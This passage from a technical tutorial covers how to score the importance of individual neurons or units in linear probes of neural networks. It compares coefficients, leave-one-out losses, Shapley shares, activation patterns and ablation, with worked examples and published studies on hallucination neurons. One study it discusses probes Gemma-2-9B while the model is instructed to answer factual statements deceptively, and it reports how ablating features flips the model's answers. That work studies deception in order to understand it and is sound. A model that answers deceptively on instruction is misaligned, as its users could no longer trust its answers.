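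The reported p-values may be too small. For MedGemma, a drop of 0.9 points is a net loss of four or five answers in 500. A loss that small would be unlikely to produce the reported p-value of 0.026, so the test probably pools the five seeds. On TriviaQA, accuracy varied between seeds by only about 0.003, but new samples of 500 questions would vary by about 0.02. This suggests that the seeds reused the same questions, in which case the pooled answers aren't independent.

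The direction of the effect also fits poorly with the idea that these neurons produce false answers, because suppressing them lowered accuracy when it should have raised it. Doubling them lowered accuracy too, which fits general disruption better. Suppression may instead have made the model less compliant and more likely to answer "I don't know", which the scoring counts as an error. That explanation would be consistent with Gao and colleagues' account. Accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check for damage to the model's general abilities.

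Other experiments point in different directions:

- Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero in three models. The hallucination rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant, and tripling the activations had no significant effect either.
- Vankadaru and colleagues compared selected and random neurons directly. The selected ones changed the output by 0.0042 more, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of their 16 tests of targeted changes against controls was significant after correction for multiple testing, although some had too few hallucinations to detect much.
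- Chen and colleagues raised the accuracy of titles from 76.3 to 82.8 per cent by suppressing the neurons selected for titles. Suppression did better than random ablation for four of the five parts of a reference (p = 0.062).
- Nguyen amplified the 38 selected neurons and found 6.3 points more compliance with misleading text, while random neurons had no such effect.

Chen and colleagues' result is less clear than it looks. Their random ablation removed at most a few hundred of 1.77 million neurons, yet it cut title accuracy to 59.9 per cent. This surprisingly large loss makes the selected neurons look better by comparison. Each condition also covered only about 100 references. Overall, the evidence for an effect on over-compliance is stronger than the evidence for an effect on factual accuracy, but the best independent support for the over-compliance effect is a blog post that was not peer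 reviewed.

### The comparison that is still missing

Cavus and colleagues conclude that small sets of neurons predict hallucination, but that the method does not locate hallucination in a unique set. Their evidence supports this even without the disputed intervention, although it covers only two models from one family and uses five resamples per dataset. They describe their thresholds, such as 0.7 for correlation and for overlap, as practical guidelines without a theoretical basis.

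Every probe in the study also takes all 348,160 neurons as inputs, so the checks show how the selection changes with new data and a different penalty, but not how it changes when other neurons or layers are removed. Refitting the probe on neuron 4146 alone and then on all 10,240 neurons of layer 16, with the same examples and a range of penalties, would test this. If the neuron's coefficient were large in both of these fits but near zero in some whole-model fits, neurons in other layers would be the likely reason it is not always selected.

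## What each importance score can show

Suppose that test found that neuron 4146 had a large coefficient when probed alone and when probed with its layer, but a coefficient near zero in the whole-model probe. Whether to call the neuron important would still depend on what the researcher wants to know. The table lists four common questions and scores that can be used to answer them. The values are for unit A in the example with three correlated units, which together explain 40 per cent of the label's variance.

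| Question | Score | Unit A |
|---|---|---|
| Does the unit carry information about the label by itself? | Variance explained by a probe on that unit | 0.25 |
| Does it add information to a given unit set? | Fall in explained variance after refitting the probe without it | 0.0125 |
| What share of the joint performance belongs to it? | Average gain from adding it, over all orders of adding units | 0.092 |
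| Does the network use it? | Change in the network's behaviour after ablation | Unknown |

The last entry is unknown because activations and labels don't determine it. Finding it requires changing the unit and running the network again. The joint coefficient is missing from the table because none of these questions can be answered directly from it.

### Information alone and information added

Unit A has a correlation of 0.50 with the label, so by itself it explains the square of that, 25 per cent of the label's variance. This score stays the same whichever other units the researcher records, though it can change with the choice of sentences. It is far above chance, since with 2,000 examples the best of 348,160 unrelated units would explain only about 1 per cent. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because suppressors and units in an exclusive-or relation score zero alone but help predict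 the label when combined with other units.

To find out what a unit adds to a set, the researcher removes it, refits the probe on the remaining units and measures how much worse the probe predicts. For least squares without a penalty, the loss of explained variance is

w_j² × (1 − R_j²),

where w_j is the joint coefficient of a standardised unit and R_j² is the share of its variance that the other units predict. For A this gives 0.25² × 0.2 = 0.0125. The formula also shows how coefficients can exaggerate a unit's contribution. A's coefficient is 73 per cent as large as B's, but leaving out A costs only 30 per cent as much as leaving out B.

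Refitting is essential because it lets the other units compensate for A. If the researcher keeps the old weights and sets A to its mean, the explained variance falls by w_A² = 0.0625, five times the loss after refitting. Shuffling A's values among the verbs, called permutation importance, doubles the fall to 0.125. Both figures measure only how much one probe relies on A. Dalvi and colleagues' test showed the same difference in real data, where training new probes shrank the gap between their top and bottom neurons from 63 points to 4.

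Leave-one-out refitting also works for logistic probes, with the loss measured in log-probability or accuracy on held-out data. It compares predictions rather than coefficients, so the rescaling caused by non-collapsibility doesn't affect it.

A unit can have a positive loss without encoding the property. Leaving out the suppressor N lowers explained variance by 20 percentage points, although N contains no information about tense. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) finds that permutation importance also assigns importance to suppressors. This is reasonable when measuring what helps the probe, but misleading when trying to locate where the network represents tense.

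A score of zero is just as easy to misread. In the example with four identical copies of a unit, removing any one of them doesn't reduce the probe's performance, because three remain. In a whole-model probe with many more units than examples, removing almost any single neuron will reduce performance too little to distinguish from noise.

### Shapley shares

A researcher can add a unit to the probe first, last, or at any point in between. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages the unit's gain over all these cases. To compute it, the researcher adds units one at a time, records how much each raises the explained variance, and repeats this for every possible order, of which there are six for three units.

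| When A enters the probe | Number of orders | Gain in explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.2500 |
| After B, before C | 1 | 0.0278 |
| After C, before B | 1 | 0.0011 |
| Last | 2 | 0.0125 |

The average gain is (2 × 0.2500 + 0.0278 + 0.0011 + 2 × 0.0125) / 6 = 0.092. For d units, the same calculation is

share of j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [R²(S with j) − R²(S)],

where S runs over all subsets of the other units, |S| is the number of units in S, and R² is the explained variance. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed this average for regression in 1980. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) points out that it is equivalent to a Shapley calculation.

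The main argument for Shapley shares is that they divide the probe's whole performance among the units without depending on an arbitrary order. A, B and C get 0.092, 0.107 and 0.204, which add up to the 0.403 they explain together. Leave-one-out losses add up to only 0.18. The products of each unit's correlation and coefficient also add up to 0.403, but A's product is −0.125, and a negative share of explained variance is hard to interpret. Shapley shares of R² on the training data can't be negative, because adding a unit never makes a least-squares fit worse. They also don't depend on the scale of the activations, as *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) notes.

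*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) shows that, with two units, the method gives each unit what only it can explain plus half of what both can explain. In the layer with A and B, each unit adds 0.028 to what the other explains, and either can explain the remaining 0.222, so each gets 0.028 + 0.111 = 0.139.

The Shapley share also changes with the unit set. A's share is 0.25 alone, 0.139 in its layer and 0.092 in the whole set. Its sign is stable, unlike the sign of A's coefficient, but units still appear to lose importance as the set grows if we compare shares from a layer probe with shares from a whole-model probe.

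*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) regards this as a serious flaw. In its example with perfectly correlated variables, a variable with coefficient β gets a share of β²/d, which approaches zero as the number of variables d grows. Likewise, each of the four identical copies explains 36 per cent of the variance alone but gets a share of 0.09, the same as the much weaker fifth unit. The paper prefers leave-one-out scores that are corrected for correlation. With perfect copies, the confidence interval for the corrected score is infinitely wide, which the paper considers appropriate because nothing in the data distinguishes the copies.

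Another objection is that the average combines what a unit explains alone with what it adds to the other unit, so two very different units can get the same share. The suppressor N explains nothing alone and adds 0.2025 to S, so its share is 0.101. If we replace N with a noisier copy of S that correlates at 0.45 with the label and at 0.75 with S, the copy explains 0.2025 alone and adds nothing to S, so its share is also 0.101. N has no information about tense but helps to read S, while the copy has information that S already supplies. A reader needs both numbers that went into the average to tell these cases apart.

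In larger sets, the average gives even less weight to the cases that are easiest to interpret, which are adding a unit first and adding it last. With d units, each of these cases gets 1/d of the weight. In a layer of 768 units, well over 99 per cent of the weight falls on cases where the unit is added somewhere in between.

Exact calculation is also impossible for 768 units, which have about 10²³¹ subsets. *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) describes the usual remedy of averaging over a moderate number of random orders, which Lipovetsky and Conklin proposed in 2001. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) provides confidence intervals for the shares, and *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) extends the shares beyond least squares to a family of models that includes logistic regression. When a probe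 has more units than training examples, R² on the training data reaches 1 before all the units have entered, so the researcher would have to use held-out data. On held-out data, adding a unit can make predictions worse, so shares can be negative.

### Weights and patterns

Researchers who decode brain activity have the same difficulty with suppressors. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a probe's weights, which extract a signal from the recordings, from its pattern, which shows where the signal appears. Weights have to both amplify the signal and cancel noise, and a single weight doesn't show how much it contributes to either.

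Their main example has two recording channels. Average activity differs between the two classes in channel 1 but not in channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label. The best linear classifier raises this to 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The weight is this large partly because channel 2 varies much less than channel 1. If both channels were standardised, channel 2 would have 43 per cent of the weight of channel 1, which is still large for a channel with no information about the class.

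To obtain the pattern, the researcher takes the probe's output ŝ = Σ w_j x_j and predicts each unit from it by least squares. The slope is

a_j = cov(x_j, ŝ) / var(ŝ),

or, for all standardised units together, a = Rw / var(ŝ), with R the correlation matrix as before. In the two-channel example, this gives channel 2 a pattern value of exactly zero.

For a least-squares probe without a penalty, the pattern turns out to be familiar. Its coefficients satisfy Rβ = r, and substituting this into the formula gives

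a = r / var(ŝ).

All entries in the pattern have the same divisor, so they are proportional to the single-unit correlations. A's coefficient in the whole set is −0.25, but its pattern value is proportional to 0.50. The suppressor N has a pattern value of zero. Haufe and colleagues conclude that a joint least-squares probe improves prediction but gives no more information about where the signal is than analysing each channel alone.

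With an L2 penalty, the coefficients satisfy (R + λ₂I)β = r instead, so Rβ = r − λ₂β. The pattern Rβ therefore differs from the single-unit correlations r by λ₂ times the joint coefficients. The table leaves out the pattern's division by var(ŝ), which is the same for every unit in a probe.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-unit correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pattern, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
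| Pattern, L2 with λ₂ = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

A and B no longer tie, and A comes close to C. The penalty leaves part of each unit's correlation with the label unexplained, and that part is larger for units with larger coefficients. Suppressors also keep nonzero pattern values. With λ₂ = 0.5, N has a pattern value of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for S.

With an L1 penalty, the pattern differs from the single-unit correlation by at most λ₁. For the two near-copies that correlate with the label at 0.60 and 0.59, an L1 probe with λ₁ = 0.1 had weights of 0.50 and zero but pattern values of 0.50 and 0.495. The pattern shows that the unit with zero weight also carries the signal.

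Logistic regression gives the same pattern as least squares, up to a common factor, if the activations in each class are normally distributed with equal covariances and the researcher applies no penalty. Otherwise, the two can differ.

*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) shows that the pattern depends on the weights only through the probe's predictions, which replace the true labels in the calculation. Probes that make the same predictions therefore have the same pattern, even if they divide the weight differently among identical copies. For the same reason, an inaccurate probe has an unreliable pattern, and Haufe and colleagues recommend checking accuracy on new data before interpreting the pattern.

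Patterns were also tested in a simulation with 64 channels arranged in a grid. The signal was present in two corners, and a much stronger distractor was present in one of those corners and one other. Over 100 data sets, the weights of logistic probes correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. After the weights were transformed into patterns, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. Each channel's covariance with the label matched the true pattern as well as the transformed weights did, but scores based on each channel's correlation with the label reached only 0.87, because the distractor added variance to the shared corner.

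Standardising the units turns covariances into correlations, so standardised scores have the same weakness. The distractor makes those channels poorer predictors on their own without shrinking the signal in them, so the lower scores are misleading only if they are meant to measure the size of the signal.

### Whether the network uses a unit

A pattern can show that information about tense is present in a unit, but not that later layers use it. Probes and ablation often give conflicting results in studies that compare them.

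Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, made this comparison in four image-recognition networks. Within each layer, they sorted units into 16 equal groups according to how selective they were for a class of images, such as bookcases, and how active they were overall. They trained a probe on each group to recognise the class. Then they set each group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

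Probes were most accurate on groups of units that responded more to the class than to other images, and on groups that responded less. Ablation did the most damage when the group was both selective for the class and highly active. Removing the units that preferred other classes did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class, even though a probe could recognise it very well from those units.

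This is good evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of ablation, but the method probably exaggerates the difference between the two. Setting units to zero changes highly active units more than weakly active ones. Units that respond more to other classes are probably weakly active on pictures of bookcases, so setting them to zero changes little, even though their low activation is informative. Replacing each unit with its average activation would be a fairer test. Hayne and colleagues also scored whole groups by accuracy rather than ranking single units by coefficient.

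Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the weights of a probe more directly in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model read factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively, and had to reply "True" or "False". An existing linear probe on layer 20 could tell which statements were true. Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to describe the layer's activations with 16,384 features, then ranked the features in two ways:

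- by how closely the feature's direction in the hidden state aligned with the probe's weights;
- by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in the feature.

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though that is about 20 times the overlap expected by chance. The next table shows the effects of ablating 16 features at a time. A flip is a change of answer from "True" to "False" or the reverse.

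| Features ablated | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as features high in both rankings, but flipped only half as many of the model's answers. A large probe weight was therefore a poor predictor of a feature's effect on the model.

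Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in the fourth row by how much they contributed to the probe's output, taking their activations into account, and ablating them had the largest effect. The alignment score ignores how strongly a feature is active, much as a raw coefficient ignores the scale of a unit. Some of the mismatch between the probe and the model therefore comes from a poor way of reading the probe, which qualifies the claim in the paper's title. Removing the probe's whole direction from the hidden state flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the model relies on at least some of what the probe detects.

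The difference between feature sets was also smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other. Ablating features that were high in both rankings flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, while ablating those high only in the probe's ranking flipped 8.5 per cent. The study covers one layer of one model and uses autoencoder features, not single neurons.

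### When ablation misses a unit

Ablating one unit can be misleading if other units can replace it. Suppose two neurons are each 1 on past-tense verbs and 0 on others, and a later layer produces a past-tense ending whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Ablating either neuron changes nothing, because the sum is still 1, but ablating both removes every past-tense ending. If the threshold is 1.5 instead, ablating either neuron removes every ending, so the two separate effects add up to 200 per cent. An ablation score therefore depends on which other units are intact, just as a leave-one-out score depends on which other units are in the probe.

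Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, give this as a reason why earlier ablation studies of image networks reached conflicting conclusions. In one study they review, selective units seemed unimportant when units were removed one at a time, but useful when units were removed cumulatively. Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron, whose removal hardly affected the largest model, could be a similar case in language models.

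One remedy is to ablate units in groups of increasing size and compare each group with a similar number of random units that have similar activity, but larger groups aren't always more informative. When Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features that were high in both rankings, the share of flipped answers rose to 31 per cent at 96 features, then fell to 10 per cent at 126. The last 30 features pushed the answers in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the effect. A large group can therefore have a small total effect because large effects within it offset each other.

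Ablation and single-unit scores sometimes agree. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that predicts what a mouse is seeing from recordings of its visual cortex. They selected autoencoder features for each variable, in some cases using single-feature regressions. Ablating the features selected for a variable impaired the model's ability to process it. But the autoencoder sat directly before the model's final linear layer, so no later computation could make up for the loss. Agreement is much easier to obtain there than in an early layer of a language model.

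### Scoring groups of correlated units

If several units share information, the researcher can score them as a group. Leaving out any one of the four identical copies doesn't change the explained variance, but leaving out all four lowers it from 0.45 to 0.09. The group's score is therefore 0.36, regardless of how the probe divides the weight among the copies.

NeuroX, a neuron analysis library from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, can automatically group neurons by correlation, as Dalvi and colleagues did to measure redundancy. According to the *neurox.interpretation* documentation, it ignores the sign of a correlation by default, since two neurons with opposite responses may carry the same information. Another function keeps one random neuron from each cluster. This makes a probe smaller, but researchers who rank the remaining neurons should describe them as representatives of their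 clusters, because a different random draw would produce a different list.

Clustering units by their pairwise correlations misses redundancy that is spread over many weakly correlated units. A layer or a block of neighbouring layers can be a better group for finding where information is stored.

Brain researchers use a similar method called a searchlight. They train a separate probe on each small region of the brain and interpret its accuracy instead of its weights. As Haufe and colleagues explain, high accuracy shows that information about the class is present somewhere in the region. For language models, the corresponding method trains one probe per layer or per cluster. It can show which layer or cluster contains information about a property, but not which individual units within it carry that information.

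Group scores can't always be calculated from single-unit scores. If A and B enter and leave the probe together, the pair has a Shapley share of 0.160, although their separate shares add up to 0.199. A group's share doesn't equal the sum of its members' shares when the members are always added and removed together, although *Decorrelated Variable Importance* lists this equality among the attractions of Shapley values. Researchers should therefore choose the groups before calculating the shares, preferably without looking at the labels.

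### Stability selection and bootstrapped signs

A score from one sample may not replicate in another. For penalties that set some coefficients to zero, stability selection tests this as Chen and colleagues did, by refitting the probe on many random subsamples and keeping only the units selected in more than a chosen share of the fits.

When different fits select different near-copies, all of the near-copies can miss the cut-off. Counting the fits that select at least one member of the group solves this. A large group is more likely to be selected by chance, so the cut-off for groups should come from running the same procedure with shuffled labels.

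Frequent selection doesn't prove that a unit determines the label. With a strong L1 penalty and enough data, stability selection would choose the irrelevant unit from the earlier lasso example in almost every subsample.

Researchers usually test the sign of a coefficient with the bootstrap. They refit the classifier on hundreds or thousands of resamples and compute the share of refits in which the coefficient is positive, negative or exactly zero. If several verbs come from the same document, researchers should resample whole documents, because resampling individual verbs will make the signs look more stable than they are.

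With 2,000 verbs and no penalty, A's coefficient in the whole set would be negative in almost every sample. With an L2 penalty of λ₂ = 0.5, it would be positive in nearly every sample, because the penalty moves its expected value from −0.25 to 0.09. A bootstrap measures the uncertainty from having a limited number of examples, but not how the coefficient depends on the choice of penalty or unit set.

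A stable sign also doesn't show that the unit contains the signal. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, the weights were consistently large in the corner that contained only the distractor, and a significance test would have found them significant. Combining the methods can address both problems. *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies*, a brain-imaging study, tested its weights on 10,000 bootstrap samples and also transformed them into patterns.

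### What to report with an importance score

Most of the ambiguity in published scores would disappear if studies stated a few choices. The table shows an example report for unit A, assuming least-squares probes and 2,000 verbs.

| Item | Alone | With its layer | With the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the probe | A | A, B | A, B, C |
| Scaling | Standardised | Standardised | Standardised |
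| Coefficient, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.25 |
| Coefficient, L2 with λ₂ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Loss of explained variance without A | 0.25 | 0.028 | 0.0125 |
| Largest correlation with a unit left out | 0.8 (B and C) | 0.8 (C) | None left out |

The description of the unit set should include the number of units, the layers they come from and any filter applied before fitting, since a filter can remove suppressors. Researchers should also report whether they standardised activations by unit, by layer or not at all, and whether the scores refer to raw or standardised activations.

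A report should give the penalty's type and strength, the formula of the loss and the rule for choosing the strength, because the penalty can change which features rank as most important. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic probes that had accuracies between 98 and 100 per cent on the training examples at every penalty strength. Of the top 30 features without a penalty, about 23 stayed in the top 30 with a weak penalty, 18 with a stronger one and only 4 with the strongest. The researchers left this probe out of their main analysis because its most important features depended on an arbitrary setting.

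Comparing a unit's scores from at least two unit sets, calculated on the same examples, shows how much its importance depends on the other units in the set. A single-unit score and a leave-one-out loss are a good minimum because they take little compute and measure different things, namely how well the unit predicts the label alone and how much performance drops when it is removed from the set.

If a unit is highly correlated with one left out of the analysis, its score could change when that other unit is included. In the layer analysis, A's coefficient of 0.28 makes it look like a modest tense unit, but A has a correlation of 0.8 with C, so adding C could change the coefficient a lot. For a sparse probe, the correlations to check are those with units that got a weight of zero. The researcher should also replace the units that matter most to the argument with their closest correlates and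 refit the probe.

To claim that the network uses a unit, a study also needs an ablation, and it should state the size of the group, the replacement value and the random controls. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that claims about single neurons too often lack a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. For A, one such hypothesis is that replacing A and its closest correlates with their average activations reduces correct past-tense forms more than the same change to random units of similar activity. If it doesn't, A may still predict tense well, but the study has no evidence that the network depends on it.
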